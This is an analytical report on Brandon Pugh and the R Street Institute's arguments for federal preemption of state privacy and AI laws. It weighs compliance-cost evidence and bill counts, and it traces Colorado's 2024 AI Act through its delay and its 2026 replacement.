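# Brandon Pugh on state AI laws, the regulatory patchwork and federal preemption

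## Brandon Pugh, R Street and the question of who regulates AI

Brandon Pugh is an American lawyer and cybersecurity specialist. From 2022 to June 2025 he worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, where he led the team on cybersecurity and emerging threats. He then became principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army. At R Street he pressed Congress for a single national law on data privacy, arguing that differing state rules burdened small firms and left Americans' data poorly protected. In March 2025 he extended this criticism to state laws on artificial intelligence.

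Congress had by then passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor a general law on AI, and state legislatures were taking up both subjects themselves. Pugh's R Street colleague Adam Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, counted more than 900 AI-related bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Most bills never become law, so the count reflects legislators' concerns more than companies' legal obligations. But enough passed that critics called the result a patchwork, meaning a set of differing state laws on one subject, all of which a firm active nationwide must follow.

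The dispute is mainly about whether a patchwork of state laws is a problem. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of a single national rule think a complicated mix of state requirements will hurt innovation. Opponents answer that AI is changing so fast that policy experiments are worth more than uniformity, and that states already regulate many of the fields where AI is arriving, including policing and education.

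### How a federal law displaces a state law

In the United States, the federal government and the states can legislate on many of the same subjects. When their laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority, which is known as federal preemption. Preemption can happen even if Congress never mentions the states, either because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because Congress meant to regulate a whole field by itself. Congress can also write into a statute that states may not make or enforce certain laws, which is express preemption. Kevin Frazier and Thierer (2025) set out these rules in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a question-and-answer guide that R Street published while Congress was debating AI.

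Their guide cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as an example. The act bars states from regulating the rates, routes or services of air carriers, so a state cannot cap fares. Congress did not replace the state rules with federal price controls, because the purpose of the act was to let airlines compete. Preemption can thus remove state law and leave a field largely unregulated, or it can replace fifty sets of state rules with one federal set. Much of the argument about AI is over which of these Congress would be doing.

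When Congress writes a rule, it has to decide whether states may go further. The federal minimum wage is a floor. Covered employers may not pay less, but a state may require more, and many do. The labeling of nonprescription medicine is closer to a federal ceiling, because a state generally cannot require its own extra warning on a box of aspirin. Frazier and Thierer list medicines and medical devices among the products for which a uniform federal standard spares manufacturers from complying with dozens of separate state regimes.

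Pugh wanted federal privacy law to be a ceiling that states could not exceed. Pugh (2024), in *Brandon Pugh Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that a floor, which states could build on, would leave companies facing "both a federal law and fifty state variants", adding another layer to the existing patchwork. Consumer Reports (2025) argued the opposite before the same House committee a year later. It warned that broad preemption would undo years of progress in the states and stop them from responding to new threats or repairing weaknesses in the federal law. The second concern is practical, because only Congress could fix a flawed ceiling, and Congress had been failing to pass a privacy law for years.

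Pugh was in the majority among those who wrote to the committee. Of the 45 public comments in IAPP's *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House Privacy Working Group*, 35 favored a ceiling and nine favored a floor. (Pugh sat on the research advisory board of IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals.) But organizations choose whether to answer a congressional consultation, so the tally doesn't measure what the public or the states wanted.

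A federal ceiling on state AI regulation needs a clearly defined scope. Courts may apply a presumption against preemption, reading an ambiguous federal statute narrowly to preserve the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies where Congress has expressly preempted state law. A loosely worded clause in a federal AI law could lead to years of litigation over which state laws survive.

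### From the New Jersey Assembly to the Army

Pugh had done a fair amount of work on state legislation before he argued against state-by-state lawmaking. According to R Street Institute's *Brandon Pugh* page, he was legislative counsel to the minority office of the New Jersey General Assembly, where he handled nearly all of its work on cybersecurity, emerging technology and privacy and advised a caucus of 28 members on most other subjects. He had also held elected and appointed posts at the local, county and state levels, and served as vice president for legislation of the association that represents New Jersey's nearly 600 school boards.

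Pugh began working at R Street in 2022, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering federal technology. He was also an officer in the Army Reserve during this time. The witness biography for his first House testimony, *Brandon J. Pugh, Esq*, describes him as an international law officer who had worked on an Army project about the resilience of critical infrastructure. He later taught national security law at the Army's legal school.

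This background shows in how Pugh talked about privacy. He tended to begin with what foreign governments and criminals could do with people's data, whereas consumer groups usually begin with what companies do to their customers. In a press interview reproduced on R Street Institute's *Data privacy experts predict some wins under Trump 2.0* page, he said of a federal privacy bill that "we can't forget that it has data security provisions in it". He said two disputes would decide whether such a bill passed, one over preemption and the other over the private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only public officials, sue over violations.

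Pugh's next job, as the Army's principal cyber adviser, took him out of the privacy debate. Congress created this post in each of the armed services through its 2020 defense policy bill, Pomerleau explains in *Army gets new principal cyber adviser*. Each adviser counsels the service's civilian secretary and military chief on matters such as recruiting and training cyber forces and buying offensive and defensive tools. The Army's post had been vacant since March 2024. Pugh was the third person to fill it and the first political appointee.

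Pugh left R Street in June 2025, in the middle of a fight over state AI laws, though no public account gives his last day there. He announced his new job as the Army's principal cyber adviser on LinkedIn on Monday, June 16, as Smith (2025) reported two days later in *Army Selects Brandon Pugh as Principal Cyber Adviser*. *Army’s new cyber advisor sets tone for priorities* (Lacdan, 2025), from the Army's own news service, also gives June 16 as the date President Trump named him. A late-August interview in Breaking Defense, *New Army PCA wants more AI-enabled cyber at the edge* (2025), puts his start about eight weeks earlier, which points to the second half of June.

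The fight was over a proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI-specific laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14, 2025, and the full House passed it on May 22 as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted to strike it on July 1. Pugh was still at R Street for both House votes and had announced his Army post two weeks before the Senate vote.

### Two teams at one think tank

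R Street describes its mission as promoting free markets and limited, effective government. The word "effective" leaves room for new federal law, and Pugh's team spent years asking for some. In 2022 the institute and Harvard's Belfer Center published recommendations for a national privacy statute after consulting more than 125 organizations across the political spectrum.

Pugh's Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team handled data privacy, data security and the national security side of AI. Thierer, who was on the separate Technology and Innovation team, wrote about AI regulation in general. The federal government twice asked the public for advice touching on both subjects in the spring of 2025, and R Street submitted two responses each time.

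On March 15, Pugh and his colleague Haiman Wong responded for the cybersecurity team to the White House's request for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Their comments, from R Street Institute (2025), cover AI in cyber defense, privacy and open-source models. They note that Thierer was writing separately on wider questions of AI governance. Thierer's paper, also from R Street Institute, covers energy, immigration, copyright, export controls and free speech. He calls a national framework to preempt state AI rules the most important item for the administration to pursue with Congress. Failing that, he suggests a "learning period moratorium", a fixed pause on new AI rules.

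The second request came from a privacy working group that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had set up to prepare a national privacy bill. Pugh responded on March 27 and Thierer on April 3, and each mentioned that the other team was also filing. Thierer answered only the working group's questions about AI and used them to argue for preemption or a moratorium. He cited Colorado's 2024 AI law and a vetoed California bill on the most capable models as examples of what Congress should stop. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium six weeks later.

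The teams' work overlapped somewhat. Pugh also answered the working group's questions on AI in comments he signed alone for R Street Institute (2025), warning of "an impossible patchwork of inconsistent rules and regulations" if states enacted their AI bills. He and Wong similarly wrote in their comments that state and local AI laws were "only making things worse" for companies already coping with about twenty state privacy laws. Pugh did not ask Congress to preempt state AI laws in either document. The preemption he requested in both was part of a privacy statute, which he wanted kept free of AI-specific provisions. Thierer agreed that Congress should handle AI separately from privacy, so their positions were compatible, but this does not mean that Pugh held Thierer's position.

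### What Pugh put on the record

Seven documents carry his views on privacy, AI and the states:

- February 2023: testimony to a House subcommittee at a hearing on economic competition with China. Pugh cited it two years later to support his warning that foreign adversaries collect Americans' sensitive data. (His 2024 statement misdates it to February 2022.)
- April 2024: a statement for the record of a House hearing on children's safety online and data privacy. It welcomes the draft American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan bill, and defends its preemption of state law.
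- June 2024: testimony to the House's bipartisan task force on AI. Pugh (2024), in *House AI Task Force Meeting on Privacy, Transparency, and Identity*, sets five conditions for a federal privacy law, one of which is that it displace state and local privacy and data security laws.
- January 6, 2025: an explainer written with Wong, R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump’s Second Administration*. It asks Washington to clear away duplicate cybersecurity requirements, and it blames federal agencies for them as well as states.
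- January 15, 2025: a second explainer, by Pugh and Ward, in *Key Data Privacy and Security Priorities for 2025*. It rejects a federal floor, and recommends Virginia's privacy law to states that insist on acting in the meantime.
- March 15, 2025: the comments with Wong on the AI Action Plan, which want the White House to endorse one national privacy standard.
- March 27, 2025: the comments to the House privacy working group, the fullest late statement of his position on preemption.

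All of these are arguments an advocate made to policymakers, and none reports original research on what state laws cost. They are reliable evidence of what Pugh thought Congress should do, but judging whether he was right about small firms or security requires looking at the studies behind them.

Pugh's traceable public record contains no op-ed, interview or press quotation about the Colorado law, California's AI bills or the moratorium, although he had opportunities to comment. He spoke at a congressional staff briefing on AI and privacy, described in Center for AI Policy's *June 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Privacy* (2024). In December 2024 he joined a panel on the incoming administration's AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, listed in CSIS's *International AI Policy*. The finding is most certain for his written work. Colorado's governor had signed that state's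 law, and California's had vetoed the frontier-model bill, before any of the four documents from 2025 appeared, but Pugh named neither state's AI legislation in them. The state measures he and Steven Ward criticized by name were privacy proposals in Vermont and Maine.

The most likely explanation is the division of labor, since state AI laws were Thierer's subject and he was already arguing forcefully for preemption. Five days before the committee vote, he and Frazier published *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), which urged Congress to get serious about the issue. Pugh may have fully agreed with the article, or he may have had private doubts about the moratorium, but nothing he published shows which.

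His years in government do not settle it either. In the August 2025 interview, he talked about using AI to find malicious code and keeping a human in charge of the decision, offering some of this as his personal view. State regulation did not come up. He still held the Army post in April 2026, when Minton (2026) reported on a prize for his work there in *Army’s principal cyber advisor recognized with cybersecurity visionary award*. President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a national AI standard instead of "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The phrase would fit in one of Pugh's filings, but the order came from the White House, six months after he had left R Street to advise the Army on cyber operations.

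## Pugh's argument that differing state rules harm innovation and security

Pugh's case against a patchwork of state laws has four premises:

1. State rules differ from one another, and states keep changing them.
2. Each new state law adds to what a company spends on compliance.
3. Small companies are the least able to pay.
4. The money and staff time come out of innovation and security.

Pugh concluded that one national rule would serve companies and the public better than fifty. Most of his premises appear in the comments he sent to the House privacy working group in March 2025, which R Street Institute (2025) published. They mainly concern data privacy, on which 19 states had by then passed comprehensive laws. He extended the argument to AI in a single sentence, warning that state AI bills, if enacted, could bring compliance costs similar to those companies already faced with privacy.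 His argument about AI therefore depends on how strong the privacy evidence is and how similar the two fields are.

### How much the state privacy laws differ

When Pugh testified to a House subcommittee in *Economic Danger Zone* (2023), five states had comprehensive privacy laws and at least 39 had considered them since 2018. He expected more to follow, and two years later 19 states had them. He also worried that one state might require companies to secure data in a certain way and another might require the opposite. This example was hypothetical, and he didn't name two laws that actually conflicted.

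State laws do differ, though. Engine, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy for startups, noted in its mid-2023 *State Policy Update* that Montana's law has a threshold of 50,000 consumers, while Texas exempts small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them. States also define sensitive data differently. For some practices, one state lets a company go ahead until the consumer opts out, while another requires consent first. A company can satisfy both by asking for consent everywhere, but it then gives up data that it could lawfully have used in the opt-out state. Complying with several state laws can therefore be expensive even when they don't contradict each other.

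Critics of the patchwork argument reply that most of these laws are similar. Many are based on the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that 16 states had enacted laws largely modeled on Virginia's. EPIC's *Protecting the Virtual You* criticizes this, because EPIC considers Virginia's law weak and blames large technology companies for spreading it. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) told the House working group that its members from both parties thought complaints about fragmentation were overstated and said that industry had helped to create the patchwork.

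Pugh answered this objection in his March comments. He wrote that the existing differences "should not be understated" when combined with those in pending bills and those likely to emerge. He added that most states can amend their laws quickly or write far-reaching regulations. This reply concedes a fair amount, since part of the burden would come from laws that states had not yet passed. But companies offer some support for his point about speed. In Engine's *Startups need a federal privacy framework that works for them* (2023), Camila Lopez, co-founder of the Miami startup People Clerk, says the company's attorneys keep warning that the rules are changing fast, which makes it hard to maintain a stable privacy policy.

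### What each added state costs

The only cost figure in Pugh's comments is his statement that each state that joins the patchwork costs startups $15,000 to $60,000 or more in additional compliance. He took it from *Privacy Patchwork Problem*, a report that Engine released in March 2023. Engine had sent the main findings to a House subcommittee a few weeks earlier. It also reported there that individual startups had invested $100,000 to $300,000 or more in privacy infrastructure and compliance, and that an average seed-stage startup with venture funding had about $55,000 a month to spend on everything.

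If the costs simply add up, the total for 19 states is between $285,000 and $1.14 million. That equals five to 21 months of all the resources of the average seed-stage startup Engine describes. Few companies of that size could sell nationwide if the upper figure were typical.

The range appears to come from interviews. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *State Data Privacy Laws*, a University of Michigan student worked with Engine from September 2022 to February 2023, interviewing people at startups about their legal, operational and technology costs. Neither the school's description nor the findings Engine sent to Congress include the number of interviews or an explanation of how Engine chose the companies. The range is best read as what some founders told an advocacy group, and it may not be typical.

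Engine has also described the range in different ways. In February 2023, it wrote that startups "spend" that much on each additional state. By that summer, it wrote that they "expect" to pay between $10,000 and more than $60,000. Founders must have been partly guessing, because only five states had passed comprehensive laws at the time of the interviews, and some of those laws had not yet taken effect.

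A more basic problem with multiplying by 19 is that similar laws share much of their cost. Suppose a startup builds a system that finds and deletes a customer's data on request. When a second state grants its residents the same right, the startup can use the same system. It still has to pay a lawyer to read the new statute, check the definitions and update the privacy notice, but this should cost less than starting from nothing. If, for illustration, each law cost 20% less than the one before, 19 laws would cost between about $74,000 and $296,000, roughly a quarter of the total from multiplying by 19.

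Engine agrees in its *2024 Playbook Privacy* (2024) that laws modeled on one another make the patchwork more consistent, but says startups still have to do similar compliance work several times. Its *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework* (2026) lists some of that work, including hiring outside lawyers for each new statute and repeating risk assessments for different states. Exemptions lower compliance costs further, since a startup too small to be covered by the Texas law doesn't have to comply with it, but amendments raise them because a company may have to pay to comply with the same state's law more than once.

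By 2026 there were 20 state privacy laws, but Engine still put startups' total investment at $100,000 to $300,000. At its minimum of $15,000 per state, the 15 laws passed since the interviews should have added at least $225,000. Either the total is out of date or it is not simply the sum of the costs for each state.

### Small firms and lost innovation

The claim that small companies suffer most is easier to defend. A lawyer charges about as much to read a statute for a client with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. In Engine's range, one more state uses up between about eight days and more than a month of a seed-stage startup's resources. Sam Caucci, the founder of 1Huddle in Newark, told Engine that dealing with many of these frameworks would take "an entire second Series A", meaning another round of early venture funding.

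A much larger estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that also wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) projects that if all 50 states had their own privacy laws, companies could pay more than $1 trillion over ten years to comply with other states' laws. Small businesses would pay at least $200 billion of this. In 2025, however, fewer than half of the states had such laws. Larger companies could also pay most of the total, so the argument about the burden on small firms depends on how much of their budgets they spend on compliance.

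Pugh's argument also requires that higher costs reduce innovation. He told the House AI task force in June 2024 that the patchwork imposed costs "that could be better allocated elsewhere", and that many companies doing good AI research were small. He offered no evidence about what those companies would do with the savings. The closest is an anecdote from Engine about a startup that delayed expanding into California because complying with the state's privacy law would take too much of its resources. The delay was a loss to the company and its potential customers, but a full accounting would also include what Californians gain from the law.

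### Four arguments about security

Pugh's security case combines four arguments he made at different times about different kinds of rules. Only one directly concerns restrictions on AI tools, and he made it to federal policymakers.

In a January 2025 explainer for the R Street Institute, Pugh and Wong argued that harmonizing duplicative and even contradictory cybersecurity rules would free security staff from excessive compliance work. Pugh made a similar case in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, urging Congress and the incoming administration to act.

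Some evidence for this comes from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which asked industry about differing cybersecurity requirements from federal agencies, states and foreign governments. A financial-sector council told the office that many chief information security officers spend 30% to 50% of their time, or more, on regulatory compliance. Other respondents said that following several regimes aimed at the same risk had reduced their spending on cybersecurity itself. ONCD's *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024) reports these as the companies' own accounts, and finance is unusually heavily regulated. A state AI law might well add to the same people's work, but these figures don't measure how much it would add.

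**Broad AI restrictions can catch defensive tools.** Some security products use machine learning to learn what normal network activity looks like and flag departures from it, such as an employee's account downloading thousands of files at night. In their March 2025 comments to the White House, published by R Street Institute, Pugh and Wong warned that restrictions on AI in critical infrastructure could unintentionally hinder these products. In January they had written that some proposals already inadvertently limited AI in cybersecurity, but they did not name any.

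This argument applies equally to state and federal AI laws, because a state could easily define AI too broadly. But it supports careful drafting, and a national rule would not necessarily help, since a badly worded federal law would cover the same tools in all fifty states.

Pugh's 2023 testimony was about how weak data protection helps foreign adversaries. Companies collect more personal data than they need, and the Chinese government or criminals then steal or buy it. This data can reveal people's health and movements, and an intelligence service can combine datasets to identify another country's agents. Pugh wanted a national privacy law that would limit collection and require companies to protect the data they kept.

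The problem here is the lack of protection in states without privacy laws. A state law that limits data collection leaves less data to steal, so the argument supports national minimum standards more clearly than it supports removing stricter state rules. Pugh also argued that a single standard would let the country deal with these threats consistently, but he didn't explain how a state with stronger protections would interfere with that.

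**Slower American development helps China.** Pugh and Wong told the White House that adversaries would misuse AI whatever rules the United States adopted, so the country "cannot afford to hamstring itself with overly cautious policies". They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, whose security failures included leaked chat histories. If Americans came to rely on such models, their data would be less safe.

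This argument counts against state laws only if they noticeably slow American AI development, and the compliance estimates don't show that they do. Pugh and Wong's own comments mention Stargate, a private venture expected to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and $60,000 per state is trivial at that scale. Their argument is stronger for small companies, which they credited with many of the most novel security products. Costs that hold back those startups could weaken American cyber defense, but Pugh and Wong didn't estimate the effect.

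### From privacy laws to AI laws

The number of state privacy laws had grown from five to 19 in about two years, so it was reasonable to expect similar growth in state AI laws. State legislators were again copying each other's bills. The Center for Tech Responsibility at Brown University (CNTR) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used computational methods to analyze 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to mid-April 2025, and found that legislators often borrow and refine language from one another's bills (CNTR and ACLU, 2026). In the spring of 2025, the R Street Institute complained about "copycat" bills on AI discrimination pending in about a dozen states.

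The word "inconsistent" is harder to justify when states copy bills. If a dozen states passed nearly the same bill, a company would mostly have one set of rules to learn. The rules might still be too strict, as R Street thought these were, but that is a separate objection, because a uniform federal law could be just as strict.

Broad AI bills did not spread in 2025 as privacy laws had. Virginia's governor vetoed one in March, shortly after the sponsor of a similar Texas bill replaced it with a much lighter version. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), legislators moved away from broad frameworks such as Colorado's 2024 act and toward narrower laws that often require disclosure. These laws cover more varied subjects than the privacy statutes do, but many companies will not be subject to any given one.

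Advocates of preemption often cited the number of AI bills as evidence of a patchwork. In March 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 bills and fifty states going in fifty directions. Hayden (2026) replied in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo from the Institute for Family Studies think tank, that few bills become law and fewer still regulate AI companies. MultiState.ai, which tracks state legislation, published a year-end count in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that was slightly higher than the earlier count Hayden used. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI.

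| Count | Scope | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| Hayden, using earlier MultiState.ai data | State AI bills, 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private-sector AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 (some awaiting signature) |

The number of bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of new laws rose by less than half. Consumer Federation of America (2025) also found that very few bills became law, using a Vanderbilt University database with 1,065 state bills active in 2025. Legislators still continued to propose bills, with more than 1,500 in 2026 according to a tally cited in *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws*.

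Of the 136 laws in Hayden's 2025 figures, 26 directly regulated AI companies. Those 26 made up about 2% of the bills introduced. Hayden also found that 33 of the 276 AI-related laws states enacted from 2023 to 2025, or 12%, contained rules specifically for developers, deployers or both. These 33 laws came from 12 states. Many of the other laws funded research and training, governed the state's own use of AI, or made sexual deepfakes a crime.

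These figures are a good answer to anyone who treats 1,200 bills as 1,200 obligations, but they are less effective against Pugh, who didn't rely on bill counts in his March comments and warned about what would happen if the bills passed. Twelve states can also be enough for a patchwork, since Engine was already complaining about privacy when only five states had privacy laws. The number of states matters less to a company than how demanding the laws are where it has customers. The 12% also depends on classification, since Hayden lists 69 laws in 28 states under consumer protection, more than twice the 33 counted as regulating developers or deployers.

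Hayden goes further and argues that the laws reflect an emerging national consensus, with states sharing concerns such as safety and transparency. But states that share a concern can still write different rules about it. Hayden notes that California requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at regular intervals, while Maine requires disclosure where a reasonable consumer might otherwise be deceived. A company could comply with both by following California's rule, much as it could comply with the privacy laws by asking for consent everywhere. Hayden accepts that a federal standard could be useful if its preemption were properly tailored.

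### States that act because Congress has not

Defenders of state laws also object that the states are filling a gap. In *Safeguarding Americans' Online Data*, EPIC's statement to the Senate subcommittee, Butler (2025) says states advanced privacy laws "in the absence of action by Congress". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made the same point about AI while Congress was considering the moratorium. It counted more than 149 laws enacted since 2019 that states might have to stop enforcing, with virtually no federal legislation to replace them.

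Pugh agreed that Congress had left a gap. The disagreement is over his comparison of state laws with a single federal law that would protect everyone and give companies one set of rules. State laws look inefficient beside such a law, but it did not exist. Compared with having no law, a state privacy law costs companies money and gives residents rights they would otherwise lack. It may also leave less data for a foreign government to steal, which was one of Pugh's main concerns.

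Pugh and Ward recommended Virginia's law as a stopgap for privacy, but Pugh proposed no model statute for AI in the documents he signed. He came closest in January 2025, when he and Wong suggested that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary framework to guide state and local governments on AI security and safety.

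## R Street's critique of the Colorado AI Act and California's frontier-model bills

R Street's criticism of Colorado's AI law and California's bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) comes from Thierer and from commentaries the institute published in 2024 and 2025, not from Pugh. Some of it repeats the patchwork argument, but most of it concerns the content of the laws, which R Street thought would do harm even if every state adopted them.

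### One hiring tool under Colorado's 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law, SB 24-205, on May 17, 2024. It was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age or disability, that results from using an AI system. The law applied to high-risk AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions on matters such as jobs, credit, housing or health care.

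Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a Denver retailer with 200 employees interviews only the highest scorers. The score could change who gets a job, so the program is high-risk. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Both would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

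The software company would have had to tell the retailer what kind of data it had trained the program on, how it had tested for discrimination, and how to monitor the results. It would also have had to post a public statement about its high-risk systems and, if it discovered that the program had probably discriminated against applicants, inform the state attorney general and its known customers within 90 days.

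The retailer had more to do, starting with a risk management program and an impact assessment that covered the tool's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It also had to notify applicants before using the score to decide, and give each rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

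Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A company that carried out the listed duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that it hadn't.

### R Street's objections and the supporters' reply

R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, a commentary on the signing, drew heavily on Governor Polis's statement. Polis had complained that the law regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent" and would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". R Street wanted the state to use its existing discrimination laws and act on real cases as they came up.

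In the commentary, R Street also predicted that small AI providers, especially open-source ones, would struggle with mandatory impact assessments. This is only partly right. Deployers had to do the assessments, using information that developers had to supply. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from the assessment, the risk program and the public statement if they didn't train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Small developers, the companies R Street was most worried about, had no such exemption. An open-source developer could have argued that the duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses", which might not include someone else adapting the model for hiring, but it would probably have needed legal advice to be sure.

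Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the law, shared some of these concerns. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the law "problematic" and asked legislators to delay it by a year. He wanted startups exempted from impact assessments. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department because they would apply to so many unprepared organizations.

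R Street's complaint about vagueness is harder to assess. In August 2025, R Street Institute's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret* called the law's duties ambiguous and compared them to presuming companies guilty until proven innocent. An article by Thierer and Kevin Frazier in *Reason* that month called the law a cautionary tale in its title. The law's standard of reasonable care is familiar from negligence law, and its presumption favored companies that did the paperwork. But a company claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified, and nobody yet knew what the attorney general's rules would add.

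The same commentary argued that removing bias may not be technically feasible, since bias is inherent in systems trained on massive datasets to produce the next most probable word. That description fits language models, but a program that scores applications is easier to test, for example by comparing how often it recommends men and women with similar qualifications. The law also required only reasonable care, which is a lower standard than eliminating bias.

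In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) gave a House Judiciary subcommittee a more careful version of R Street's position. He proposed that Congress preempt state requirements for AI audits and impact assessments, which apply before anyone has been harmed. States could still punish harmful uses afterward under generally applicable laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

Supporters of the Colorado law thought this would often come too late. Richard reported in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado's AI law* that State Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor, said the law was meant to protect people from AI systems they may unknowingly encounter when seeking a job, a loan or a college place. Thierer's approach depends on someone noticing the harm, but an applicant who doesn't know that a program scored her application has little reason to suspect discrimination and even less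 chance of proving it. The notice requirement would have helped with this, and the impact assessment might have identified a faulty program before it rejected thousands of people.

### Colorado's treatment of defensive software

Colorado's 2024 law, then the broadest state AI law, is a good test of Pugh and Wong's concern that AI restrictions could also cover security products.

The Colorado legislature had anticipated the problem. The act's list of technologies that were not high-risk included anti-malware, anti-virus, firewalls and "cybersecurity". A separate section protected companies' ability to prevent, detect and respond to security incidents by any means other than facial recognition. Developers also did not have to disclose information that would put their own security at risk.

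The exclusion didn't apply if the product became a substantial factor in one of the covered decisions. For example, if a program flagged an employee's account for unusual activity, blocking the account would be ordinary security work. But if the employer fired the worker mainly because of the alert, the program would arguably have influenced an employment decision, and the company might have to rely on the separate section about security incidents. This gap is narrow and concerns the worker's job more than the network's defense.

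Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps most of these protections. It excludes "activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity" from the decisions it covers. So Colorado's legislators, at least, regulated AI broadly without restricting defensive software.

### From delay to replacement

The 2024 law never took effect. The legislature passed it within a month of its introduction, according to the dates in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis, Weiser and the main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, soon promised in an open letter to revise it. An attempt to do so failed in the regular session of 2025. Legislators also failed to agree on changes in a special session that August, and instead moved the effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals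 and school districts then negotiated a new framework, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. The court did not rule on the merits. Both sides had agreed to the pause, The Gazette (2026) noted, and the legislature was about to replace the law.

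Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences a decision about a person. The retailer's duties shrink considerably:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developer and deployer | Existing state discrimination law applies |
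| Risk program and impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Before the decision | Notice and a description of the system | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After a rejection | Reasons, data correction, human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, data correction, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

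Rice (2026) pointed out in *SB 189*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the new law drops the exemption for small deployers. This matters less than it seems to, because the old exemption released small companies from the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement, which the new law doesn't require from anyone. Small companies do have to keep records for three years.

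Despite these changes, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026 that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and may conflict with the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FTC reasons that liability for discrimination pressures developers to alter their models' outputs, which could itself break federal law. The proposed statement gives the agency's opinion, but a court would have to decide whether federal law displaces Colorado's.

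The FTC's objection is hard to reconcile with Thierer's proposal that states rely on generally applicable laws. Colorado had moved much closer to that approach by returning discrimination claims to its existing statute, although the new law also adds rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers. If pressure from liability is enough for preemption, ordinary discrimination law could also be preempted when a company uses AI.

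The xAI case may also continue. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the repeal may make some or all of the claims moot. But under the April agreement, xAI can still ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state completes its rules, including rules for a replacement law. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to complete the main rules.

### Who was right about Colorado

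Colorado's retreat supports much of R Street's critique of the law's design. The state removed the impact assessments and the duty of care, which R Street disliked most, and its governor and attorney general had both criticized the law. Even Rodriguez told reporters at the signing that the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

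Rodriguez also gave another explanation for the repeal, telling fellow legislators that the law couldn't withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy (Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). A repeal under heavy lobbying, a lawsuit and federal pressure is weak evidence that the original rules were unworkable. No company ever had to comply with them, so we don't know what they would have cost or how much discrimination they would have prevented.

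R Street was less accurate in predicting that Colorado's law would prompt similar laws across the country. Carnegie Endowment found that, by September 2025, other states had declined to follow. In an August 2025 commentary, R Street still described the law as a model for other states, although it acknowledged that three had rejected or softened similar bills.
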